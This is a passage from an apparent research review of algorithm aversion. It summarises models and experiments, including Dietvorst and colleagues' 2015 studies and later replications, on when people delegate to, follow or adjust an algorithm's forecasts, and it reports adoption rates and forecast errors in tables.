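The judge holds the same belief about the algorithm's accuracy in the last three rows. Adherence rises only because the judge loses more by disagreeing, and decisions get worse because the judge makes less use of their own knowledge. The recommendation still helps here, but McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in other settings any recommendation leads to worse decisions than none.

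They propose two remedies. If people are reluctant to overrule one kind of recommendation, the algorithm should issue that kind less often. It could also give no recommendation in borderline cases, so that the judge can use private information without having to overrule one.

The pressure to follow an algorithm's recommendation is probably weaker when people must choose between the algorithm and their own judgment before seeing any recommendation, because there is no specific advice to go against. An organisation's staff could therefore refuse to delegate to an algorithm but follow almost every recommendation it makes.

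### Why a supervisor may never learn which is better

So far the person's opinion of the algorithm has been fixed. In practice people revise it as they see results, but a supervisor's own decisions can determine which results they see. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) models this problem with a machine that makes repeated recommendations, such as whether to perform a biopsy, and a supervisor who can overrule it. The supervisor focuses on making the best choice for the current patient, and learns whether the machine was right only if they perform the biopsy.

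An example simpler than their model shows how learning can stop. It includes only patients for whom the doctor sees no sign of a tumour but the machine recommends a biopsy.

1. The doctor thinks the machine is either good or poor at finding tumours that doctors miss. If it is good, 40% of these patients have a tumour. If it is poor, 5% do.
2. A biopsy is worthwhile if the chance of a tumour is at least 20%.
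3. The doctor starts out thinking that the machine is equally likely to be good or poor. The chance of a tumour is then 22.5%, so the doctor follows the machine and orders a biopsy.
4. Suppose the biopsy finds nothing. That result is somewhat more likely with a poor machine (95%) than with a good one (60%), so the doctor's belief that the machine is good falls from 50% to about 39%.
5. For the next such patient, the chance of a tumour is now about 18.5%. The doctor overrules the machine and orders no biopsy.
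6. With no biopsy there is no result, and the belief stays at 39%. The doctor makes the same choice for every later patient of this kind.

If the machine is in fact good, there is a 60% chance that this happens after the first patient. A doctor who began with a belief of 30% would never have ordered the first biopsy. Each decision is reasonable for that patient, and the doctor updates correctly every time. The example assumes that other patients reveal nothing about this skill. Ordering a few extra biopsies would show whether the machine is good, but a doctor can hardly justify that to the patients who would undergo them.

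Learning can also move a doctor back and forth between trusting their own judgment and trusting a machine. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have a tumour. Whether or not a patient has a tumour, the doctor is right 80% of the time and the machine 90%, and their errors are independent. A doctor who trusts their own judgment orders biopsies for the 320 patients they think have a tumour. Among these patients, the doctor is right in 50% of cases and the machine in 90%, so the doctor starts following the machine and biopsies the 260 patients it flags. Among these, the machine is right in 69% of cases and the doctor in 80%. If the doctor takes these records at face value, their confidence in the machine drops again.

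Whoever chooses the patients for biopsy looks worse in this example, because the biopsies reveal all of that person's or algorithm's false alarms, while the healthy patients correctly left alone are never tested. A doctor who understood this could correct for it, but the raw success rates would mislead anyone who did not.

De Véricourt and Gurkan show that a supervisor may remain in doubt forever about whether the machine decides better, regularly overruling it but never ignoring it completely. The supervisor may also come to believe wrongly that the machine is better. ESMT Berlin (2023), where both are professors, explains in its summary that repeated overrides need not come from algorithm aversion, because the setting itself can stop people from finding out whether they or the machine decide better. Laboratory experiments often avoid this problem by showing participants every outcome, including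 those of forecasts they rejected.

### When to automate, advise or leave the decision to a person

If people misuse advice in predictable ways, an organisation can divide up the work accordingly. It can let the algorithm decide some cases, show people the algorithm's prediction in others, and have people decide the rest without a prediction.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) provides a method for dividing cases between an AI and people in tasks with two possible answers. The method relies on measurements of how well people decide when they see AI predictions with different levels of confidence, and does not require a theory of why people respond as they do. Suppose that when the AI is 95% sure, people who see its prediction get 92% of cases right, because they sometimes overrule it wrongly. The AI should decide those cases. If the AI is 60% sure and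 people who see its prediction get 75% right, people should decide.

An online fact-checking experiment tested the approach. Participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight and put in less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy was to automate the cases in which the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. Most of the benefit came from automation, and showing people the predictions added very little. Participants underweighted the predictions more because they were overconfident in their own information than because they had a low opinion of the AI. The experiment provides direct evidence for distinguishing these two causes, which a refusal to delegate or a low weight on advice cannot distinguish alone.

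An algorithm that advises may also need different output from one that decides. In McLaughlin and Spiess's jail example, an algorithm deciding alone should jail a defendant when its score is above 0.25. If it advises a judge who has no added reluctance to deviate from its recommendation, it should recommend jail only above 0.5, because the judge has further information and can still jail people the algorithm would release. An experiment that uses the same output for delegation and advice may therefore disadvantage one of them.

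Even a designer cannot guarantee that combining two sources will help. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) considers rules that turn several probability forecasts into a yes-or-no prediction. Each forecaster is calibrated, so, for example, events they give a 60% chance happen 60% of the time. The theorem shows that any fixed rule guaranteed never to do worse than the least accurate forecaster must essentially always defer to the same forecaster.

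Suppose a person gives ten events a 60% chance, and six of them happen. Those six may be events to which the algorithm gave a 30% chance. A rule that averages the two forecasts gives each of the six a 45% chance, so it wrongly predicts that none of them will happen. The algorithm can still be calibrated if enough of its other 30% forecasts are for events that do not happen. This is consistent with the gains from combining forecasts in the two-forecast model, where the person knows how the errors are related. Without that knowledge, a person can defer to one source out of caution, without trusting it completely. The paper suggests one workable form of collaboration, in which one party steps in only to correct the other's obvious errors.

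### What a single choice leaves out

A person who can change their mind has a reason to try an algorithm they doubt. Suppose someone has 20 forecasts to make. They think there is a 40% chance that the algorithm would earn them 5 cents more per forecast than their own judgment, and a 60% chance that it would earn them 5 cents less. If they must choose once for all 20, delegating would lose them 20 cents on average, so they should refuse. But if a single forecast would reveal which is true, and they could then switch back, trying the algorithm would gain them 37 cents on average.

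The same person, with the same low expectations, would refuse the algorithm in an experiment with one binding choice but accept it in one that let them switch. Early adoption of a reversible tool may therefore show only that people think it is worth testing. In this example, the trial stops being worthwhile once switching back costs more than about 62 cents, so a company should be more confident in a system before adopting it if leaving would mean retraining staff or rebuilding software.

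What people delegate also affects their skill. In the student example, a participant with an error spread of 21 should hand a single series of forecasts to an algorithm with a spread of 20. But if practice would reduce their own spread to 17, they might do better over many series by refusing at first. Someone who delegates for years may lose the knowledge needed to spot the algorithm's mistakes, which makes a right to override it less valuable. In Aghion and Tirole's model, principals who give up formal authority put less effort into becoming informed. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI advice by allowing the information people gather for themselves to change when advice is available. High reliance after several years could then be a sensible response to declining skill, even if the person's opinion of the algorithm has not improved.

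## Experiments with a single all-or-nothing choice

The best-known evidence of algorithm aversion comes from five experiments with 2,367 participants that Dietvorst and colleagues published in 2015. They tested whether people would stake their pay on a statistical model after watching it make mistakes. Later researchers kept the all-or-nothing choice but changed the alternative to the algorithm, what people stood to lose by giving up control, or the kind of decision. Their results differ so much that the aversion found in 2015 can't be a general rule.

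### The 2015 experiments

In three of the experiments, participants played admissions officers at a business school. They read eight facts about each real past applicant, such as test scores and essay quality, and predicted the applicant's percentile among classmates on a measure of later success. The measure combined grades, the respect of fellow students, the prestige of the first employer and career progress two years after graduation. In the other two, participants ranked US states from 1 to 50 by number of departing airline passengers, using facts such as population rank and the number of major airports. In both tasks, the model used the same kinds of facts as the participants.

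Four of the experiments began by randomly assigning participants to one of four groups. The first group made practice forecasts, 15 for applicants or 10 for states, and learned the true result after each. The second saw the model's forecasts and the true results. The third made practice forecasts and also saw the model's, along with the results, and the fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own official forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus. The first experiment had 10 official forecasts and paid $1 for each one within 5 percentiles of the true result. The airline task had one official forecast, worth $1 if perfect and 15 cents less for each rank of error.

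Participants made their own official forecasts even if they had bet on the model, so they couldn't save effort by delegating or get more practice by not delegating, two motives that complicate delegation at work. People's forecasts had 15% to 29% more error than the model's in the applicant task and 90% to 97% more in the airline task. In the first experiment, the model's forecasts would have earned $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for people's own.

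Most participants who had not seen the model's forecasts chose the model, including those who had seen only their own results. In all four experiments that varied experience, people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it. In the first experiment, the share choosing the model was roughly 40 percentage points lower among people who had seen both the model's and the human's results than among those who had not seen the model's, judging from the test statistics that Dietvorst and colleagues report. The difference was about 13 and 15 points in the two airline experiments, and about 23 points when the alternative was another participant's forecasts.

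Across the five experiments, 83% of those who saw both records saw the model do better. The drop also appeared among these people in three of the four experiments, but in the smaller airline experiment it could have been chance. In the first experiment, 29 of the 90 people who saw both records had not seen the model do better, so they had some reason to prefer their own forecasts. Leaving them out shrinks the drop from about 40 points to about 32.

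A majority sometimes chose the model even after seeing it make errors. In the larger airline experiment, nearly 800 participants thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast. Among these participants, 63% of those who had not seen the model perform chose it, compared with 55% of those who had.

### What happened to confidence

After the choice, participants rated their confidence in each source from 1 to 5. In the first experiment, they also estimated how often each came within 5 percentiles of the truth.

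| What participants had seen | Confidence in the model | Confidence in own forecasts | Model thought to be within 5 percentiles | Own forecasts thought to be within 5 percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither record | 3.04 | 2.70 | 47% | 37% |
| Own record | 3.17 | 2.47 | 48% | 27% |
| Model's record | 2.49 | 2.60 | 28% | 33% |
| Both records | 2.63 | 2.66 | 37% | 32% |

Seeing the model perform lowered people's confidence in it by about half a point. Seeing their own mistakes had no reliable effect on their confidence in themselves, although those mistakes were larger than the model's. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose faith in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

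But much of the faith people lost in the model had been unjustified. Judging by the bonuses, the model's official forecasts were within 5 percentiles of the actual result about 18% of the time, and participants' own forecasts about 14%. People who had seen no forecasts expected the model to be that close 47% of the time, so seeing its forecasts made people's estimates more accurate. In the larger airline experiment, those who had seen neither record expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states perfectly, but it ranked only about 6 perfectly. Advertising an algorithm's forecasts as near-perfect could therefore lead people to lose faith in it once they see its errors.

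People who had seen both their own record and the model's thought, on average, that the model was accurate slightly more often than they were, yet most of them chose their own forecasts. They may have wanted to keep control, or disliked the model in a way the ratings did not capture. It is hard to tell because participants gave their ratings after they had chosen, and in most of the experiments after they had finished forecasting, so some may have adjusted their ratings to fit the choice.

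The second experiment gives better evidence about self-confidence. All its participants saw both records, but the researchers randomly varied the payment rule for accuracy. Some participants earned money for a forecast within 20 percentiles instead of 5, and this easier target made fewer of them choose the model. They were about as confident in the model as the other groups were (2.84 against 2.73), but more confident in themselves (3.20 against 2.67).

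Participants also thought the model was better than people at weighing facts consistently and avoiding obvious mistakes, but worse at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Their belief that people learn better was no reason to keep control in these experiments, because they weren't told any results between official forecasts.

### Pricing control and changing the alternative

A yes-or-no choice is more informative if the experimenter repeats it with different payments. In *Measuring Preferences for Algorithms*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2024) gave participants a menu that varied the payment for handing control to an algorithm. A participant who refuses to delegate for an extra 50 cents but agrees for $1 values control at somewhere between those amounts. A single choice at 50 cents would show only the refusal. Information about the algorithm's performance made participants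 more willing to rely on it, but they still used it less than its accuracy warranted.

Two further experiments, on hiring and forecasting, in *Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) asked the same people about delegating to an AI and, separately, to another person. Participants delegated too little to both, even when they knew that both would outperform them, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the person. The paper attributes much of what looks like algorithm aversion to a general preference for making one's own decisions. Overconfidence might explain part of it, since a participant can believe that an agent is better than most people and still expect to beat it. Under either explanation, if the experiments had offered only the AI, these refusals would have looked like a problem with algorithms.

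Another solution is to not let participants decide for themselves. In an investing experiment at the University of Mannheim, the participant in each session who scored best on a finance and numeracy test became a fund manager. The others chose whether this person or an algorithm would invest for them, and could switch before each of ten rounds. In every round, the manager and the algorithm each made six choices between a bond that paid €3 and a stock that paid €5 or €1. The stock was unpredictable enough that even a perfectly informed investor would have picked the worse option 30% of the time, so everyone saw both make mistakes.

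When fees were equal, 56% of investors chose the algorithm at the start. The share fell to 44% in the fourth and fifth rounds, then rose to 63% in the last two. A researcher asking for a single binding choice might therefore have reported mild algorithm aversion after the third round but would have reported the opposite after the eighth. Investors reacted about as strongly to the manager's past results as to the algorithm's, with no sign that they reacted more strongly to the algorithm's mistakes.

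Fees affected choices far more than whether an algorithm or a human manager did the investing. When one option cost at least €1 more per round, over 80% of participants chose the cheaper one. The algorithm earned only about 58 cents more per round than the managers, so paying €1 extra for it would have left participants worse off on average. Someone who strongly disliked algorithms would be expected to pay extra for the manager, but few participants did.

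People don't always choose an algorithm over another person. In *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025) gave representative samples in six countries ten imagined decisions, most of them involving serious risks. A strong majority in every country wanted a human to decide. But in *Ruled by Robots*, over 60% of participants preferred an algorithm to decide how to redistribute money, although they viewed humans' decisions more favourably.

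### Delegating a moral decision

Surveys often find that people object to machines making moral decisions. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, tested whether people feel the same when they have to make such a decision themselves. In two experiments with 5,639 participants, the choice was whether a donation would provide a mosquito net for one child or vitamin A supplements for seven children. The researchers paid out the chosen donation for one participant in ten.

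Participants could make a decision themselves or delegate it, half of them to an AI and half to another participant. They learned nothing about how the delegate would decide. Most people in every group kept the decision, but more delegated to the AI than to another person. In the first experiment, 17% delegated to the AI and 6.75% to the person. In the second, which used broader samples from Germany and the United States, 27.8% delegated to the AI and 18.3% to the person.

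It's hard to read this as trust in the AI's accuracy, because the decision had no agreed right answer. Hüholt and Szech argue that many people delegate to escape responsibility and then convince themselves to think more highly of the AI. In the second experiment, some participants made the choice hypothetically. Real consequences raised delegation to the AI from 25.9% to 29.7% but lowered delegation to a person from 20.7% to 15.9%. They also raised ratings of AI's moral ability from 2.63 to 2.81 out of 5 among people who could delegate to the AI. Among those who could delegate only to a person, the rating was 2.47 either way.

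The researchers assigned these conditions at random, so existing opinions of AI can't explain the difference in ratings. The difference is small, though, and participants again gave their ratings after choosing. Participants in the first experiment gave a different account of their choices. Of those who delegated to the AI, 44% said it would decide better and 19% said they wanted to hand over responsibility. For those who delegated to a person, the figures were 4% and 44%. If Hüholt and Szech are right, some of the people who praised the AI's judgment were justifying a choice they wanted to make anyway. Delegation would then cause the stated trust, whereas most studies of reliance assume that trust comes first.

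### Trading control for better results

Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, measured how much control matters compared with the quality of the outcome by having participants compare an algorithm with a human expert. Each option had either high or low expected benefits, and either gave the participant the final say or did not. In this report's terms, an option without a final say was full delegation, and one with it was advice that the participant could refuse. Participants marked their preference on a scale from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm) rather than making a yes-or-no choice.

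| Decision | Algorithm offers low benefits | Algorithm offers high benefits | Algorithm gives no final say | Algorithm gives final say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined investment | 2.57 | 4.97 | 3.49 | 3.99 |
| Imagined date | 2.89 | 4.19 | 2.66 | 4.36 |

In the imagined investment, the expected return (3% or 21%) mattered far more than control. When the researchers repeated the experiment with £1 of real money, control had no detectable effect. In the dating experiment, control mattered more than the chance of a good match (75% or 95%). People showed no overall preference for the human or the algorithm in either investing experiment, and a slight preference for the human in dating.

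The two-forecast model suggests that the results may differ because participants wanted control where they had private information to use. Most participants knew nothing about short-term share prices that could improve on the recommendation, so a right to refuse it was worth almost nothing, but people do know something about whom they would like to date. This explanation requires no special attachment to control and no distrust of algorithms. The investing result also depends on the size of the gap in returns, and control might have mattered more if the choice had been between 9% and 10%.

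### Repeated choices and beliefs that carry over

Some experiments ask people to accept the AI's answer or act alone, but let them choose again for every case. Each refusal has little consequence because it applies to only one answer. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* reports an experiment in which 240 people each made 30 such choices. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

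Participants did three tasks in random order, answering ten questions each on grammar, planning a day's travel and images. The researchers scripted the AI's answers so that 30% were right in grammar, 60% in travel and 90% with images. For each question, participants chose whether to answer or let the AI answer. Whatever they chose, they then saw both the AI's answer and the correct one, so they didn't need to delegate to find out how accurate the AI was. After every question, they estimated the AI's chance of being right on the next.

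These estimates carried over from task to task. When a participant's estimate of how often the AI was right was 10 percentage points higher at the end of one task, their starting estimate in the next was about 3 points higher. The researchers treat this as an error because the tasks were unrelated and, in their view, a rational person should start afresh. That standard seems too strict, since participants knew they were using the same AI, and its performance in one task could reasonably count as some evidence of its general quality.

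Within a task, participants changed their beliefs in the right direction but only about half as much as Bayes' rule requires. If a correct answer should have raised someone's estimate by 6 points, the estimate typically rose by about 3. In the two-forecast model, even a small change in belief can reverse an all-or-nothing choice. Small changes in belief are therefore compatible with the 2015 experiments, in which a few visible mistakes led many people to abandon the algorithm. Among people with the same belief about the AI, greater confidence in their own ability also reduced delegation, as it had in the second experiment from 2015.

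Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024), in *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, found a more complicated kind of carry-over. Their 611 participants played farmers who predicted how much water two crops needed. They had a good rule of thumb for the easy crop but had to work out their own for the hard one. When the AI made systematic errors on the hard crop, people delegated the easy crop to it less often, even though its forecasts for that crop were the best available. When it made systematic errors on the easy crop, people correctly delegated the hard crop to it more often. A general loss of faith would have reduced delegation in both cases. Perhaps people who saw the AI fail at the task they did well came to think of it as a specialist in the other.

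In both experiments, whether people delegated one task depended partly on how well the AI had done on another. A company that tests employees' trust in an AI's legal summaries could get a different result depending on whether they had just used it to write code.

### Where an all-or-nothing choice fits

In the 240-person experiment, the researchers used a binary choice for two reasons. Working with a chatbot involves many small decisions about what to ask, check and edit, so it is hard to link a belief to an act of reliance. A single choice between the AI's answer and one's own makes that link easier to measure. They also argue that the choice is realistic, because code editors and writing assistants show suggestions that users accept or dismiss.

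The second argument is weaker because people who use a writing assistant read the suggestion before they accept it and can edit it afterwards, while participants in the experiment saw the AI's answer only after choosing. All-or-nothing experiments better match decisions that people make before any output exists. An investor who picks an automated fund, or a company that hands its pricing to an outside supplier, must commit based on a record and a promise. The experiments reproduce that commitment, and participants lose money if they choose badly. Real consequences matter because, in the donation experiment, they changed delegation to the AI and delegation to the person in opposite directions.

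The lack of a middle option is a more serious problem in some tasks than in others. For the business-school applicants, the correlation with the true outcomes was 0.53 for the model's forecasts and 0.16 for participants' own. Both used the same facts, so their forecasts were probably positively correlated. In that case, even the best mixture of the two would have had a correlation of at most about 0.55 with the outcomes. Someone who cared only about accuracy should therefore have relied almost entirely on the model, and the lack of a middle option doesn't justify participants' bets on their own forecasts.

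A single all-or-nothing choice does not show how much weight each participant would have given the model's forecast. Dietvorst and colleagues collected data that could have helped to show this. After each official forecast, participants saw the model's number and guessed whether it or their own was closer to the truth. The researchers treated this case-by-case measure of trust as exploratory and did not analyse it in the paper.

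In the donation experiments, participants who kept the decision did not get the AI's advice, so the majority who declined to delegate may include many who wanted that advice. The dating experiment suggests that such people are common. Its participants leaned towards the human expert when the algorithm would decide for them, but slightly towards the algorithm when it would only recommend a match.

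## Experiments that allow limited changes to the forecast

Dietvorst and colleagues tried to reduce the aversion they had found in their 2015 study by letting people who chose the model change its forecasts slightly. Many more people then chose it, and later experiments with other tasks have mostly found the same. But the option to adjust came with other changes, so the increase doesn't prove that people wanted control. In the first experiment, people who were only shown the model's forecasts made final forecasts about as close to the model's as people who were offered an adjustable model did.

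### The first experiment

The student task described at the start had 288 participants in a university laboratory. Only 32% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts. The share was 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% when they could replace 10 of the 20 forecasts.

Participants who chose an adjustable model generally made smaller or fewer changes than they were allowed. Those who could adjust the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles adjusted them by an average of 4.71. Those who could replace ten forecasts replaced 8.54 on average, and only 39% replaced all ten. This second group made larger changes, averaging 10.58 percentiles across the ten forecasts they could change.

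Both groups made smaller errors and earned more than the group that could not change the model. Dietvorst and colleagues attributed this to more people using the model, which made better forecasts than its users did.

People in the fourth group, who saw every forecast and used it freely, ended up 8.18 percentiles from the model on average. People who forecast without seeing the model's numbers were 18.66 percentiles away. If everyone moved the same share of the way towards the model, these figures imply that they gave it a weight of about 56%. In a similar group given the same model, two-thirds of people refused to use it at all.

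Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that part of that movement may reflect anchoring on the model's number rather than a considered opinion of it. This anchoring did protect people from very large errors, as nobody in the group was off by more than 28 percentiles on average.

### How close each group came to the model

The average distance between people's final forecasts and the model's is a reasonable measure for comparing all four groups, because it includes the people who declined the model as well as those who accepted it.

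The researchers measured the whole-group distances for the two free-use groups. The other whole-group distances below are rough estimates, which assume that the forecasts of people who declined the model were as far from the model's as those of the average person forecasting without it. With the 10-percentile cap, for example, the 76% of people who accepted the model were 4.71 percentiles away and the other 24% are assumed to have been 18.66 away, which gives an average of 8.1.

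The table also includes an experiment from an earlier version of Dietvorst and colleagues' paper. In that experiment, 1,040 people recruited online did the airline task from 2015, with help from a model that was off by 4.3 ranks on average. Unaided forecasts in that task were 7.91 ranks from the model's.

| Group | Chose the model | Distance among those who chose it | Average distance for the whole group |
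|---|---|---|---|
| Student scores, no changes | 32% | 0 | 12.7 percentiles |
| Student scores, up to 10 percentiles each | 76% | 4.71 | 8.1 percentiles |
| Student scores, 10 of 20 replaceable | 73% | 5.29 | 8.9 percentiles |
| Student scores, free use | No choice | – | 8.2 percentiles (measured) |
| Airline ranks, no changes | 47% | 0 | 4.2 ranks |
| Airline ranks, up to 5 ranks each | 75% | 1.83 | 3.4 ranks |
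| Airline ranks, 10 of 20 replaceable | 77% | 2.09 | 3.4 ranks |
| Airline ranks, free use | No choice | – | 2.6 ranks (measured) |

Free access brought people about as close to the model as a limited right to adjust did in the student task, and closer in the airline task. The estimates may even be biased in favor of the limited groups, because people who turn down an adjustable model are probably unusual. Among those who declined the model in the airline task, people who could have replaced ten forecasts made larger errors than people who were offered only a fixed model (9.02 ranks against 7.70).

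Two groups can have similar average distances from the model's forecasts even if their members use the model very differently. With a cap, most people stayed very close to the model and a minority worked entirely without it, while with free access nearly everyone had some help from it. A cap therefore keeps the group closer to the model on average only if few people decline to use it. Based on the distances in the table, the two averages would be equal if about 25% of people declined in the student task and 13% in the airline task. In the experiments, 24% and 25% declined.

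The airline task also shows that an adoption rate can be a poor guide to accuracy. Of the people who could replace ten forecasts, 77% chose the model, compared with 47% of those who could change nothing, but the first group's forecasts were no more accurate. People who declined the model made poor forecasts, and some who chose it made large changes that lost much of its advantage. The group limited to 5-rank changes did somewhat better, though its gain over the fixed-model group could have been due to chance. The free-use group made clearly smaller errors than the fixed-model group.

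### What happens as the cap tightens

The second experiment in the published paper tested whether giving people more control over a model's forecasts made them more likely to choose it. It involved 816 people online and again used student scores. When people could not change the forecasts, 47% chose the model, compared with 71%, 71% and 68% when they could change them by up to 10, 5 and 2 percentiles.

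Adoption did not differ detectably among the three caps, but with about 208 people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Adoption under the widest cap could plausibly be anywhere from 12 points higher to 6 points lower than under the tightest. Allowing changes of up to 2 percentiles raised adoption by 21 points, so this probably mattered more than widening the cap from 2 to 10 percentiles, even if widening it added the full 12 points.

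The size of the cap had a much clearer effect on adherence. People who accepted the model moved an average of 5.00 percentiles from its forecasts with a cap of 10, 2.61 with a cap of 5 and 1.33 with a cap of 2. In the group with a cap of 10, lower adherence offset most of the gain in adoption. Far more people in that group chose the model than in the group with the fixed model, but the group's forecasts were not detectably closer to the model's. The forecasts of the groups with caps of 5 and 2 were clearly closer. All three groups with caps made smaller errors than the group with the fixed model.

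### Choosing again after seeing the errors

In the 2015 research, seeing the model perform put people off using it, but people in the first two experiments chose before they had used the model. The third experiment therefore had two rounds of ten forecasts. In the first round, all 818 participants had to use the model. The researchers assigned half of them to use its forecasts unchanged, a quarter to adjust them by up to 10 percentiles and a quarter to adjust them freely.

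Both groups that could adjust the forecast were more satisfied with their method than the group that could not, whether or not their adjustments were capped. Differences in confidence were small and could have been due to chance. In the first round, people who adjusted freely earned 18 cents on average, slightly less than the 19 cents earned in the other two groups.

Participants then learned their average error and their pay, and chose a method for the second round. They could use the model's forecasts unchanged, adjust them, or make their own without seeing the model's. Some people could adjust the forecasts only up to a cap, while others had no limit. In every group, over 80% chose to use the model's forecasts, adjusted or unchanged, and adjusting them was the most popular option. Among people who had adjusted forecasts in the first round, 53% of those with a cap and 51% of those without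 one chose the same method again.

| Method chosen for the second round | Average error (percentiles) | Average distance from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Model with changes of up to 10 percentiles | 17.90 | 5.04 |
| Model unchanged | 18.20 | 0 |
| Model with free changes | 20.25 | 7.67 |
| Own forecasts, model not shown | 24.50 | 14.72 |

People chose their own methods, so some of these differences may come from differences between the people who chose each one. Careless forecasters may have been more likely to work alone. But the researchers decided who was offered the capped or free version, and the groups offered the cap made smaller errors overall. This is the best evidence that a cap improves accuracy. It also fits the break-even calculation. Based on the distances in this table, a cap should keep a group closer to the model as long as fewer than about 27% of people work alone, and only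 11% to 19% did.

Adjusting the model's forecasts seems to have made people more willing to delegate to it completely. Of the people who had adjusted the model in the first round, 30% chose to use it unchanged in the second, compared with 12% of those who had been required to use it unchanged in the first.

This may be because they had come to trust the model more. At the end of the experiment, they rated it more highly relative to themselves than the other group did. But they may have rated it that way because trying the task showed them how hard it was. The group with the unchanged model had only looked at its forecasts in the first round, so they made none of their own and got no feedback on their own ability. They ended up believing that their average error was smaller than the model's, while people who had adjusted its forecasts thought the two were about equal.

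The earlier version of the paper also reported that people who could adjust the model's forecasts were more forgiving of its errors, because only the group that couldn't adjust them became significantly less satisfied and confident after learning the model's results. The published version dropped this claim. People gave their second ratings while looking at two alternative methods, so their satisfaction might have fallen because they saw a more attractive option.

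### Replications

Other researchers have also found this rise in adoption. In a preregistered study, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) had 280 people predict hourly bicycle rentals from the weather, the time of day and the type of day. Demand ranged from 0 to 1,000 bikes, and the researchers told participants that the model was off by 80 on average. When the model's forecast was fixed, 51.1% of people chose to use it, compared with 73.9% when they could adjust it by up to 50 bikes.

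About half the participants also saw charts of how each factor raised or lowered the model's predictions. If people refuse models because they can't see how the models work, the charts should have increased adoption. Adoption was 63.9% with the charts and 60.2% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the test was weak. People saw the charts once, before they knew they would have to choose, and the researchers calculate that they would need 1,289 participants to reliably detect the small effect on accuracy they observed.

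The errors in this experiment resemble those in the airline task. People offered the fixed model were off by 128.3 bikes on average, those offered the adjustable model by 109.5, and those who saw every forecast and used it freely by 100.0. The last two figures did not differ significantly, but errors varied about half as much from person to person in the free-use group, probably because nobody in that group had to work without the model. If people who accepted the fixed model were off by the advertised 80 bikes, those who declined it must have been off by roughly 179.

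Bohlen and colleagues noted that 67 of the 68 people who beat the model had access to its predictions. They suggest that access helped people find and correct the model's mistakes, but chance could explain much of the result. About 165 people could both see and change the model's forecasts, and some 40% of them beat it. Anyone who makes small changes to 20 forecasts will sometimes come out ahead by luck, while someone working alone, with errors twice the model's, has almost no chance of beating it.

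*Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* (Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues, 2021) reports a German experiment that compared changing a model's forecasts with changing how the model works. In the experiment, 157 students forecast a share price that averaged €100, and they could choose to use a computer's forecasts. Among students who could not influence the computer's forecasts, 44% chose them. The share was 69% among those who could change each forecast by up to €5. A third group could choose once how heavily the computer should weigh market sentiment, one of its four inputs, and 58% of this group chose the computer.

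The data don't establish the researchers' conclusion that people want the final say over results and that influence over the process is not enough. The 58% was not significantly higher than the 44%, but with about 52 people per group, it was not significantly lower than the 69% either. The students were also told that sentiment mattered less to the price than the other three inputs, which may have made control over it seem hardly worth having.

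Adjusting the forecasts reduced accuracy very little in this experiment. The students changed the forecasts by €2.11 on average, and their average error was €13.52, compared with €13.40 for those who used the forecasts unchanged. Students who relied on their own forecasts were off by €18.28.

In *A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control*, Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) recruited participants on two online platforms and only partly replicated the finding that people are less averse to an algorithm when they can modify its predictions. They warn of problems in reproducing the effect. People were more willing to use a model if they could choose the type of algorithm behind it, but not if they could change its inputs. Giving people control over both the process and the predictions worked no better than giving them control over one.

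### Is the effect special to algorithms?

If letting people adjust forecasts makes them more willing to use an algorithm by overcoming their dislike of algorithms, it should have less effect when the forecasts come from a person. Dietvorst and colleagues tested this in a supplementary experiment with 2,014 participants. Some could use a statistical model's forecasts of student scores, and others could use the forecasts of an earlier participant who was not an expert. The researchers described both sources as off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some participants could adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles, and the others could not adjust them.

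Letting people adjust the forecasts raised the share who chose the person's from 21% to 41%, and the share who chose the model's from 46% to 69%. In both cases, the odds of accepting (the number who accepted for each one who refused) rose by a factor of about 2.6, so the effect seems to apply to any imperfect source to which people must commit in advance. When they couldn't adjust the forecasts, people were about twice as likely to accept the model as a person with the same average error, so it's hard to attribute their refusals to a dislike of algorithms in particular.

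A later result in *Putting a human in the loop* points slightly the other way. When people chose between an algorithm and another person, a right to adjust the forecast raised the algorithm's share by 7 percentage points from 66%. That share shouldn't change if the right made both options more attractive to the same degree, so people may feel a somewhat greater need to correct an algorithm. But this effect is small compared with the effect on choices between either source and people's own forecasts, where the right raised acceptance of the source by 20 to 23 points.

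The experiments with a limit on each change give fairly consistent results.

| Experiment | Chose fixed forecasts | Limit on each change | Chose adjustable forecasts | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student scores, laboratory | 32% | 10 percentiles | 76% | 44 points |
| Student scores, online | 47% | 10 percentiles | 71% | 24 points |
| Student scores, online | 47% | 2 percentiles | 68% | 21 points |
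| Student scores, supplementary | 46% | 5 percentiles | 69% | 23 points |
| Airline ranks | 47% | 5 ranks | 75% | 28 points |
| Bicycle rentals (Bohlen and colleagues) | 51% | 50 bikes | 74% | 23 points |
| Share prices (Gubaydullina and colleagues) | 44% | €5 | 69% | 25 points |

Letting participants adjust the model's forecast raised the share who chose to use the model by 21 to 28 percentage points in every experiment except the first, which is the most cited. The rise was larger there because unusually few of the laboratory participants accepted the fixed model. Participants accepted the adjustable versions at about the same rate in all the experiments.

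### Some control, or something else

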